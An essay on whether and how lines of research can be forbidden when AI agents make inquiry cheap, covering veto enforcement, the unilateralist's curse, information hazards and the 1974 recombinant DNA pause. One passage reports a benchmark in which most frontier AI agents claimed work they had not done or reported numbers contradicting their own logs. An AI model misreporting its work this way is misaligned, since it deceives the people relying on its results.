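# Forbidding Lines of Research When AI Can Investigate Almost Anything

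## What a veto on research is, and what cheap AI research changes

A veto on research is a decision by someone other than the investigator that a line of inquiry must not go ahead, or must not go ahead yet. A line of inquiry is a question, or a group of related questions, together with the work needed to answer it. Legislatures have vetoed research by statute, funding agencies through the terms of their grants, and journals by declining to publish results for security reasons. Ethics review boards, which must approve research on people before it starts, can veto it by withholding approval. Scientists have also bound one another, usually by a moratorium, which is a temporary halt to a kind of research. Most of these decisions rest on the idea of forbidden knowledge, which Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), in *Forbidden Knowledge*, describe as knowledge that people consider "too sensitive, dangerous,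 or taboo to produce".

A refusal to allow or fund research is a veto when the objection is to the inquiry itself, so that no improvement in the proposal would change the answer. Most research that never happens was not vetoed. An agency with forty applications and money for ten projects rejects thirty because it ranked other work higher, and the rejected applicants may revise their proposals or try another funder. The American ban on federal funding for most embryonic stem cell research, which CBS News listed among the formal limits on scientists, was a partial veto, because it applied only to federal money. The distinction is not always clear, since an agency can leave a subject unfunded for decades by ranking it low every time, and an outsider would struggle to tell that from a ban.

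Unspoken rules make a veto even harder to define. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Perlis and Merz, 2005), an earlier article of the same name, reported interviews with 41 scientists. Half felt constrained by formal limits, and more felt constrained by informal understandings of what they could study and how. Nobody formally decides on these understandings, so nobody can appeal against them or count them. "We don't know really what's not being done," Merz told a reporter.

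### The six points of enforcement

Whoever vetoes a line of research has to enforce the veto somewhere between the first idea and the finished product. The possible points are asking the question, getting data, running computations, doing experiments, publishing the results and applying them.

A veto can target the question itself. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the Catholic Church's admonishment of Galileo for investigating, as well as promoting, the theory that the earth goes round the sun. A veto can also apply to data, as when the custodian of a collection of medical records releases them to one applicant but withholds them from another whose question it finds objectionable. At the computation stage, a company that rents out processors or access to an AI model can decline to run a job. This matters especially for in silico research,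 which is done entirely by computation and so never reaches a laboratory where someone else might intervene.

The best-known veto on experiments dates from mid-1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they had jointly discussed its safety. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes that episode and also gives an example of a veto on publication. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some thought useful to makers of bioweapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for material especially prone to misuse. A veto can also apply at the last stage, when research is put to use. A government might let laboratories build a gene drive, a technique that makes nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene, and still forbid anyone to release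 the organism into the wild.

An early veto prevents more harm than a late one, but also more good, because it stops the benign uses of an answer along with the dangerous ones. A late veto is more precise, but by then the knowledge exists and can leak. After the question has been asked, a veto at any stage also depends on a gatekeeper the investigator cannot easily do without: a custodian, a supplier of computing, a laboratory, an editor or a regulator. Without that gatekeeper, nobody is in a position to enforce the veto.

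### Scarcity, the veto nobody cast

Few people have ever been able to do research, and those few had limited time. Khosrowi, in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, a philosophical study of AI in scientific discovery, notes that investigators who know exactly what they want to find may still lack the time, resources, access or ability to look for it. Often they do not notice the question. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson used published work on blood viscosity to connect fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, which no publication had directly linked. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, draws the general lesson that hypotheses can be implicit in the literature but go unnoticed because no human can read all the relevant papers. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, make a similar point about theory, that intuition guides scientists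 to promising subsets of the possible models but leaves most possible models unexplored.

Scarcity therefore acted as a hidden veto. It held back cures as well as weapons, and left no record of what it had prevented. It also made deliberate vetoes easier to maintain, because a moratorium is much easier to keep when it has to bind only a few hundred specialists who know each other and depend on the same funders than when it has to bind anyone with a computer and an AI subscription.

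AI has greatly reduced the time some of this work takes. Biomni, a biomedical research agent from Stanford University, took 40 minutes to clean and analyse more than 450 files of glucose, food and activity data and propose hypotheses from them. Its senior author, Jure Leskovec, estimated that the same job would take a person 60 or more hours, according to Technology Networks' *AI Co-Scientist Created To Accelerate Biomedical Research*. That would make Biomni at least 90 times faster, though the comparison relies on a developer's estimate of the human time.

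AI has also made research ideas easy to generate. Khosrowi describes SciMuse, a system that generated 4,400 research ideas for 110 research group leaders of the Max Planck Society to rate. Nearly a quarter scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest. He also reports a trial in which a group at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist a question about gene transfer between bacteria that the group had already answered in unpublished experiments. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the mechanism the group had found. A veto on publication rests on the hope that a finding one laboratory withholds will stay unknown for a while. AI that can produce results like this shortens that delay but doesn't eliminate it, because the system produced only a ranked list of guesses, and it took experiments to show which one was right.

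### What AI systems can do in late 2026

Broadly, an AI scientist is an AI system that carries out several steps of research with little human direction. King reserves the name "AI Scientist" for a system that combines hypothesis, experiment, interpretation and revision, so a language model that writes a research paper does not necessarily qualify. He distinguishes such a system from assistants that work under close direction, agentic systems that run many-step computational studies, and self-driving laboratories that choose and perform physical experiments within a fixed domain.

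Such papers have nonetheless got past human referees. The AI Scientist, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, had three manuscripts reviewed for a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance, with marks of 6, 7 and 6, according to ČT24's *AI poprvé napsala vědeckou studii, která prošla recenzním řízením* (2026). A system called Carl had three of its four papers accepted, although people had contributed to them in varying degrees, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). These acceptances are weak evidence because a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the successes, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They add that when the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that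 about half of the accepted papers would be rejected in a second review.

A larger trial ran from August to November 2026 on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints. Agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 manuscripts in twelve weeks, with code and data attached, and founded a journal in which they acted as authors, editors and referees. People set the broad directions and the budgets. Two AI judges compared 202 of the manuscripts with recent human preprints, without knowing which were human. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian press account, reports that the agents scored higher on experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) but lower on novelty (7.05 against 7.45) and significance. The rigour scores deserve some suspicion, because when the organisers tested the weightier review comments by running code and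 checking data, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases, according to Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ* (2026).

AI agents do much worse on harder tests. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and for the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine frontier agents each attempted 15 of these problems, all computational, with the conditions stated in advance and no time limit. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that didn't match its own logs. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4; the other six agents never passed it. The standard was strict,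 since a paper failed if it missed one condition, and the grader was itself an AI system, GPT-6 Astra. But any bias towards its own work would have improved Astra's results, and Astra's papers still failed to meet every condition.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model credit and extra computing, and asked the papers' own authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering unaided. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, answered criticism by adding caveats, and stopped with over half the credit unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. A repeat of one task with a different model went much the same way.

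So the effort needed to carry out research has fallen faster than the effort needed to judge it. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, concede that even with more than four thousand rated ideas from SciMuse, they cannot yet explain what makes an idea interesting. Physical work also still needs people. A yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden generated 1,933 hypotheses by machine and tested some of them with robots, but researchers chose which to pursue and did part of the handling (The Brighter Side of News, *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*). Automation is uneven across fields. OpenAI released hundreds of machine-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, and AI developers say their models do a growing share of AI research.

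This has opposing implications for vetoes. Today's agents do not turn a layman into a competent scientist, so the number of people who can pursue a hard question has grown much more slowly than the number who can put one to an AI. But research can do harm without being publishable, because someone who wants a dangerous result needs it to work only once and doesn't have to convince a referee. The agents' tendency to invent results would hamper that person too, unless they knew enough to catch it.

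### How many people a veto must hold back

Suppose N actors could each do a forbidden piece of research, and each goes ahead with probability p, independently of the others. The veto holds only if all of them abstain, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N.

| Capable actors (N) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |

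Even if each actor has only a 1% chance of breaking the veto (p = 0.01), the veto is more likely to fail than to hold once there are 69 actors. For small p, the result depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of actors who break the veto, because (1 − p)^N is then close to e^(−Np). Having ten times as many capable actors therefore raises the risk about as much as making each actor ten times as likely to break the veto. For the veto to have a 90% chance of holding among 1,000 actors, p must be no higher than about one in 9,500. The risk also accumulates over time. If p is 1% per year, ten actors have a hundred chances to break the veto over ten years, and the veto has a 37% chance of lasting the decade.

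The simple formula assumes that investigators decide independently, but they share laws, employers and professional habits, which mostly favours the veto. If a shared norm stops everyone in half of all possible circumstances, and each actor proceeds with probability 2% in the other half, the average probability is still 1%. Yet the veto now holds 57% of the time among 100 actors and 50% of the time among 1,000, where the simple formula gives 37% and almost zero. Shared restraint can therefore preserve a veto even among many actors, but when it fails, it fails for many of them at once. AI may strengthen the correlation, because copies of one model don't decide independently. Jimenez and colleagues worry that when many groups query the same models their methods converge, and groups that rely on the same few models would also run into the same refusals.

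In other ways the formula overstates the veto's chance of holding. It treats p as fixed, but an actor who suspects that others are proceeding has a new reason to proceed. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium fission might sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which started the British project. Increasing the number of capable actors can therefore also raise p for each of them. The formula also assumes that p is the same for every actor. If one actor has a 50% chance of going ahead, the veto has at most a 50% chance of holding, however unlikely the others are to proceed.

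### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues show that p can arise from honest mistakes alone, without malice or greed. In their model, each of N agents wants to act only if the act would serve the common good. Nobody knows the act's true value V*, so each agent relies on an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. When V* is negative, an agent acts mistakenly with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The probability that at least one agent does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same calculation as before.

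Suppose agents estimate the value of an act whose true value is −1, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty. The chance rises even though each agent's judgement is no worse, because the most optimistic agent decides for the group, and the highest estimate tends to be higher in a larger group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the goods' value.

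Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which agents in such situations become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. Agents can pool their evidence, though sharing dangerous knowledge may itself be the harm. They can raise their own threshold for acting by asking what the act would be worth if everyone else had judged it a bad idea. In one version of the model, where the true values are also spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is an estimate of 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Or they can defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote while keeping their private opinion. A vote limited to those able to do the research would leave out people who never acquired the means because they thought it a bad idea, along with everyone else who would bear the consequences.

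The same mathematics gives a reason not to let many people hold a veto. If any one of five reviewers can block a project whose true value is +1, and their errors are distributed as before, at least one of them will block it 58% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument, that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. They reply that these successes may be more memorable than the failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset too much deference in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes the objection further, arguing that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters still hold people back, and that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, the dangers are already widely understood. The first claim is persuasive as a warning against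 a general habit of deference. The second assumes that people can see the danger before anyone acts, but Thomas Austin, for example, expected little harm from the rabbits he released in Australia in 1859.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model and asks where it matters. He argues that a researcher whose computer screening finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because the drug must go through many later stages designed to catch mistakes before it is approved. The curse matters where no such stages exist, as with small chances of enormous harm, badly regulated fields and new technologies. By that test, an over-optimistic computation matters mainly when it is itself the finished product, with no competent gatekeeper left to check it.

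## The philosophical case for and against forbidding questions

The unilateralist's curse gives people a reason to hold back only if there is research that nobody should do. According to a long tradition in science, there is no such research, because knowledge is morally neutral and only its use can be wrong. If this neutrality thesis is true, a society that fears a discovery should regulate what people do with it and never forbid the question.

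### Is knowledge neutral?

The thesis rests on three premises. A finding harms nobody until someone acts on it, the person who acts is responsible for the harm, and investigators cannot control who that person will be. Investigators therefore do no wrong by finding things out. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *Unacceptable Images*, attributes a view of this kind to people he calls the "scientific faithful". They accept limits on method and condemn the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. But they think moral judgement of the results belongs to whoever applies them.

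Kitcher then imagines research that would reveal how to cause an explosion far bigger than Hiroshima's by cooking broccoli, bananas and bluefish. Anyone could follow the recipe and any use of it would be disastrous, so even the faithful may agree that nobody should look for it. They would add that such cases are extremely rare, because the consequences of almost all research are unpredictable. They may be right, but they have then given up the principle of neutrality and are relying on an estimate of how often investigators can foresee harm, which could be badly wrong for a particular field.

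In *An Inquiry Into Inquiry* (1976), the biologist Robert Sinsheimer disputed the premise about responsibility. He called the scientist's habit of leaving applications to society "very largely a cop-out", because society "lacks both the means and the will" to refuse them. He argued that people usually adopt whatever gratifies them, makes money or seems to strengthen national defence, often very quickly, and that an investigator who can foresee this shares some responsibility for it. He also doubted that anyone would enjoy living in a society with enough control to refuse applications, or that science would thrive there.

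The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas questioned whether inquiry is harmless until someone applies it. He argued that science inherited its claim to complete freedom from a time when knowing meant contemplation, which leaves its object unchanged, but an experiment is an action, so moral rules apply to it as they do to other actions. In *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1976), he considered the hardest case, research on people. He thought the main wrong was to make the person "a passive thing merely to be acted on", which he considered worse than using someone as a means (quoted in Humanum Review's *Treating the Body as a Thing*).

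However, Jonas's argument restricts experiments, and it still allows researchers to pursue a question if they have a harmless way to answer it. Computer-based research often provides one, since simulating a poison exposes nobody to it. His argument then applies only if the computation uses data wrongly taken from people, or if its output can do harm without further experiment. As more research moves from the laboratory to the computer, his argument applies to less of it.

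*Are There Things Which We Should Not Know?* concludes that no topic is forbidden in itself, but none is guaranteed to be permissible. Starting an inquiry can be wrong if it would threaten something else of value, if the answer would destroy a person's private sphere, or if humankind is not ready for the answer. These cases defeat the neutrality thesis, but they do not by themselves justify a veto, because an inquiry can be wrong even when no one else is fit to forbid it.

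### Arguments for leaving inquiry free

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic argument that nobody is fit to forbid questions. Its main premises are that whoever suppresses an opinion may be mistaken, however certain they feel, and that open discussion is how people discover such mistakes. Suppression therefore removes the means of correcting the suppressor. Mill added that a false opinion may contain some truth, and that people who never hear their beliefs challenged come to hold them as prejudices and may eventually forget what those beliefs mean.

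Kitcher replies that Mill had a particular kind of opinion in mind. *On Liberty* followed centuries of argument about religious freedom, and it mainly defends people's right to examine the beliefs they live by. Mill limited that freedom to pursuits that do not deprive others of the same freedom. Kitcher uses this limit to argue against some research on group differences in ability, but it also matters outside that dispute. Discussion can correct a false theory, but a working recipe for a pathogen is dangerous because it is correct, so discussion cannot make it safer. Mill's argument is therefore very strong against a veto on claims about how the world is, but weak against one on instructions for making a weapon.

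Other defenders of free inquiry appeal to the value of truth. If knowledge is good in itself, then forbidding an inquiry deprives people of something good even when the answer has no practical use. But something can be good in itself and still be outweighed. Kitcher points out that science has always sought significant truths rather than just any truth, and that what counts as significant depends on human interests, including practical and moral ones. American physicists failed to get public money for the superconducting supercollider, a giant particle accelerator, because politicians judged other needs more urgent. Someone can think that decision short-sighted, as many physicists did, without thinking that research should get public money regardless of other needs.

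#### Whether a censor can know enough

One argument against forbidding questions is that a censor can't judge a question too dangerous without knowing roughly what the answer is, and nobody knows that before the inquiry. Supporters can cite many surprises. Breeding experiments on fruit flies eventually led to medical genetics. In 2022 the magazine New Humanist described how doctors noticed that men exposed to mustard gas in the First World War seemed far less likely to develop cancer, which led to one of the first chemotherapy drugs. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, told the magazine that such luck doesn't prove science had to take that route. She said nobody would claim that chemotherapy could never have existed without chemical weapons.

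A censor needs only to estimate the probability of harm, and for some questions the stated aim of the research is enough to do that. Sinsheimer's example was research on cheaper ways to separate isotopes, which he expected to produce "slightly cheaper power, far easier bombs". Forty-three years later, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* used nearly the same example, laser isotope separation. The consequences of research are much easier to foresee when investigators ask how to make something than when they ask whether something is true, because they have already said what success would produce.

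Suppose a line of inquiry has probability q of causing a harm H and otherwise brings a benefit B. Its expected value is (1 − q)B − qH, which is negative when H/B is greater than (1 − q)/q. If q is 1%, the harm must be more than 99 times the benefit to justify stopping the work. If q is 0.1%, the ratio must exceed 999, and if q is 10%, it need only exceed 9. A censor who knows only that q lies between 0.1% and 10% has no good basis for deciding whether to forbid work whose possible harm is 50 or 500 times its benefit, but can still decide if the harm would be a million times the benefit. Unpredictability is therefore a good argument against most vetoes, except where the possible harm is enormous.

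AI could give the censor a better estimate of what research would find. A reviewer might use a system such as Google's co-scientist to predict an experiment's result before approving it. But making the prediction is already part of the inquiry, and if the predicted result is dangerous, the reviewer now has a dangerous document to protect.

#### Whether anyone can be trusted with the power

Sinsheimer accepted that people with power to restrict inquiry would probably abuse it, and cited the Inquisition and Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who used political backing to suppress genetics. The argument is that authorities who may forbid harmful knowledge will also decide what counts as harmful, and will see knowledge that embarrasses them as harmful. *Threats to Freedom of Scientific Inquiry* (1976) gives the example of fascists whose hatred of Jews extended to the results of their work.

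Vetoes on research can also spread without a tyrant imposing them. In 1996 the US Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". According to New Humanist, the agency treated this as a ban on all gun violence research until Congress clarified the law in 2018. *En/En. Tegen Ideologische begrenzing van academische vrijheid* (2023), a Dutch essay, argues that ideological limits lead to self-censorship in whole institutions as well as in individuals. That fits what scientists told Kempner and colleagues about unspoken rules.

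Douglas accepts bans if they are explicit, precise, known to everyone and open to debate. For example, when the French Académie des Sciences stopped considering papers on perpetual motion in the 1770s, after decades of charlatanry, people who objected at least knew what they were objecting to. Her conditions are sensible, but a veto on dangerous knowledge may be unable to meet them, because fully explaining the danger can reveal the knowledge. An authority can therefore be most safely trusted with vetoes on things the public already knows are dangerous, because it can give its reasons openly.

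#### What scientific freedom is for

Torsten Wilholt, a German philosopher of science, thinks that scientists too often invoke their freedom without defending it. In *Forschungsfreiheit* (2012), he blames the stalled debate on how little people know about the reasons for freedom of research. In *Scientific freedom* (2010), he reconstructs two of these reasons. The epistemological argument is that the collective pursuit of knowledge is more efficient when researchers are free, because they will try several approaches and a central planner does not know which will work. The political argument is that citizens need scientific knowledge to form their political preferences, so the major political powers must not control how scientists produce it.

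Wilholt thinks people must weigh both arguments against other interests in each case, and he wants an appeal to scientific freedom to start a public debate rather than end it. Both arguments also depend on conditions that may not hold. The epistemological argument, for example, is weaker if free researchers all choose the same approach. It also concerns science as a whole, which can probably survive the loss of one line of inquiry. The political argument is harder to set aside when the forbidden question concerns the government or a policy people are about to vote on.

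### Arguments for limits

Sinsheimer accepted several familiar grounds for restricting research, including the dignity of people in experiments, physical hazard and cost. More controversially, he proposed delaying some research because of how society would use the results. Discoveries about the atomic nucleus and the nucleic acids had given people immense power, he argued, while nature and human institutions could absorb only so many mistakes. He thought society would not refuse the applications of a discovery, so scientists should sometimes put off a question until people could handle the answer. He wanted "guidance and pacing, not eternal prohibition".

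His four examples have held up unevenly. Isotope separation remains a good one. He feared that a simple way to choose a child's sex would distort the sex ratio, and parents in parts of Asia later did distort it, though through ultrasound and abortion. He also doubted the wisdom of indiscriminate research on ageing, which is now an ordinary field of medicine. His fear that contact with a superior extraterrestrial intelligence would crush the human spirit remains untested. A distinguished biologist thinking carefully about his own era identified only one clear danger among the four, which supports occasional restraint but not a long list of forbidden subjects.

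He returned to the theme in the spring 1978 issue of the journal *Daedalus*, which was about the limits of scientific inquiry. In the same issue, Sissela Bok's "Freedom and Risk" considered researchers' freedom alongside the risks of their work. If freedom is weighed against risk, researchers have the strongest claim to it when they are only thinking and the weakest when they run hazardous experiments.

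In *Limiting science*, Baltimore (1978) defended molecular biologists against some critics who wanted to steer them towards subjects like fertility and away from genetics and ageing. He argued that society wants basic science to work, and that it works only if scientists choose its direction. He concluded that society may set the pace of basic science but should not prescribe its direction. This distinction is useful for a whole budget but does not work for a single subject, because slowing genetics while fertility research continues also changes the direction of biology. Sinsheimer had asked for pacing too, so the two men's disagreement was over whether the pace should vary from one question to another.

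Nicholas Rescher, an American philosopher who wrote on forbidden knowledge in the 1980s, argued that knowledge is one good among several. He thought some information is unsafe for people to have because they are poorly equipped to cope with it. But people have coped with many ideas that once seemed unbearable. Charles Darwin told his friend Joseph Hooker that disclosing his theory was "like confessing a murder", and most societies have coped with it. Rescher's argument is more convincing for an individual, such as someone who would rather not learn that they will develop an incurable disease. Letting that person decline the result solves the problem without stopping the research.

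The philosopher Deborah Johnson thought that both sides were asking the wrong question, because arguments about forbidding particular lines of inquiry distract from how society chooses the directions of science and who makes those choices. The traditional idea of forbidden knowledge assumes an authority that already knows what effects the knowledge would have. Human authorities have only partial knowledge, and the research they judge already reflects somebody's interests, because people chose to pursue it over something else.

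She was right that values influence research long before anyone proposes a ban. Her approach also suits disagreements that more evidence won't settle. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, told New Humanist that embryonic stem cell research was a felony in South Dakota while a California agency was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it. But choosing priorities well restrains only people who need support from the institutions that set them, so it does little to stop someone from pursuing a dangerous question at home.

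### Information hazards and the vulnerable world

Much of the current vocabulary for dangers of that kind comes from Bostrom. In 2011 he defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information, and divided such hazards into types. A data hazard is specific information that can do harm, such as the DNA sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that can do harm even without the details, such as making a bomb from nuclear fission. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many available ideas is the dangerous one. Bostrom also described information that endangers the person who has it. For example, knowledge of birth control could expose a woman in the 1600s to accusations of witchcraft.

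Withholding data protects the public only while people who have the idea cannot work out the data for themselves. That used to take a well-resourced team, but as AI systems get better at working out details, more ideas become as dangerous as the data. Publishing a precise list of forbidden questions may be fair to investigators, but it creates an attention hazard. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangers are. The map would answer the complaint that nobody can foresee these dangers, but it would also be useful to anyone looking for a weapon.

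In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make civilisational devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and global cooperation. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false.

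To illustrate a black ball, Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not persuade many colleagues to stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If the US government banned nuclear physics, the students and lecturers it had shut out would wonder why, and some of them would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. Bostrom therefore expects a ban to fail in the end, although people often cite his vulnerable world hypothesis in favour of forbidding research. He calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", and thinks a complete halt to invention would itself be a catastrophe.

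He does defend delay through his principle of differential technological development, under which society slows dangerous technologies and speeds up protective ones, so that the defence arrives before the danger or soon after it. A black-ball technology might also need rare skills and equipment at first, in which case screening the staff of a few laboratories could provide several years of delay.

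Bostrom's argument has three premises. Some technology may let a few people devastate civilisation, some among billions of people would use it whatever the penalty, and no ban can keep it undiscovered for ever. If all three are true, then once the technology is discovered, only a state that can detect and stop every attempt to use it will keep its people safe. He illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software classifies what they are doing, and officers review anything suspicious. He estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

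Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or many thousands. If the number required is equally likely to fall in any of three to six orders of magnitude, a halving covers only log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of one order, which is 5% to 10% of the range. On the same assumption, a tenfold increase in the number of people who could do the damage would cover a whole order, or 17% to 33% of the range. AI could cause such an increase by reducing the expertise needed.

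Bostrom himself lists serious objections to the surveillance. It could protect despots from rebellion and help the majority impose its opinions on everyone else, and people who knew they were being recorded might become guarded and conventional. A world government strong enough to require it everywhere would be a single point of failure. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these risks. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson questions the premise that small groups are becoming more destructive, because he has not seen a data series that shows this for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also warns that extreme and unlikely scenarios are a bad basis for general policy, just as hard cases are a bad basis for law.

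Hanson's demand for data is reasonable, although data on past attacks could leave out the risk from a technology that doesn't exist yet. The objection about conformity is more damaging, because universal monitoring would discourage far more inquiry than a narrow veto. A veto would therefore be the milder policy if it worked, but enforcing one against research run on private computers could require much the same monitoring.

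### When the inquirer is an AI system

Several of the arguments for freedom of research are meant to protect the researcher. Mill's argument, as Kitcher reads it, is meant to protect people who are deciding how to live, and an AI agent screening molecules is not doing that. Baltimore gave scientists responsibility for the direction of their work, which assumes that someone can answer for the choice. Even truth seems to be valuable in itself only if somebody understands it, and a machine-written result that nobody reads adds little to human understanding. Unless AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, stopping one does not interrupt anyone's vocation or override anyone's conscience.

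Most research done by AI begins with a person's request, and that person has the same freedom of inquiry when using a machine. A student who asks an AI system about evolution is inquiring as much as one who goes to a library. The case for freedom is much weaker when an agent pursues a question it chose from thousands it generated, because no person wanted that particular answer.

Human researchers have also restrained one another. In 1915 the chemist Clara Immerwahr condemned her husband, Fritz Haber, for his chlorine attack at Ypres, calling it a "perversion of the ideas of science". She did not stop him, but a weapons project that needs hundreds of specialists depends on their willingness to take part, and any of them may refuse or warn outsiders. A project staffed mostly by AI agents needs far fewer willing people. Replacing researchers with AI agents therefore weakens part of the case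 for freedom and removes a safeguard that made formal vetoes less necessary.

Arguments based on the interests of readers and the public are just as strong when a machine does the research. People still need knowledge that the powerful do not control, and open discussion to discover their mistakes. The danger that bans will be abused may even grow, because a government that persuaded a few AI companies to block a subject could hinder millions of investigators at once. Information hazards also remain, since a recipe for a weapon is equally dangerous whether a person or a machine discovered it.

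Baltimore's compromise fares worst. Governments could set the pace of basic science because it depended on their grants, but they have no such control over research that costs only an AI subscription. To slow it, they would have to restrict the AI system, the data or the question itself.

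## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 and who may decide

In July 1974 David Baltimore and ten other American biologists published a letter asking colleagues throughout the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The pause that followed is still the usual example of scientists restraining themselves. It also started an argument over whether scientists should be the ones to decide, and two years later a city council imposed its own halt. Four years after the letter, Baltimore argued that society should leave the direction of basic science to scientists.

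### The letter of 1974

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had been joining DNA from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He described the work at a summer school in Sicily in 1971. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the affair, quotes his recollection that about eighty people then stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards over beer. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put his molecules into bacteria, but he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

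Other laboratories moved quickly. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that copies itself, into *E. coli*, where its genes made the bacteria resistant to the antibiotic tetracycline. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers, and the Academy's president asked Berg for advice.

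The result was *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), known as the "Berg letter". Its signatories asked scientists to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not already carry. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, which might spread cancer genes through bacteria that live in people. They also asked colleagues to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

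They therefore vetoed only experiments and left everyone free to ask questions, publish and discuss. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the pause as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so the evidence for this is mainly that no breach came to light.

The pause was easy to comply with because it lasted about seven months and left most of molecular biology alone. Only "several groups" were planning the work it covered, and some of the scientists best able to break it had signed the letter. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Boyer and Cohen, who were not on the committee planning the meeting, decided together to sign. The National Library of Medicine attributes the self-regulation that followed to scientists' sense of professional obligation, their habit of taking guidance from NIH committees, and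 their dependence on the NIH, which paid for the vast majority of the projects and could stop paying. The same pressures probably helped the pause hold.

### From a pause to conditions

In February 1975, about 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and that standards should be stricter at first and change as knowledge improves.

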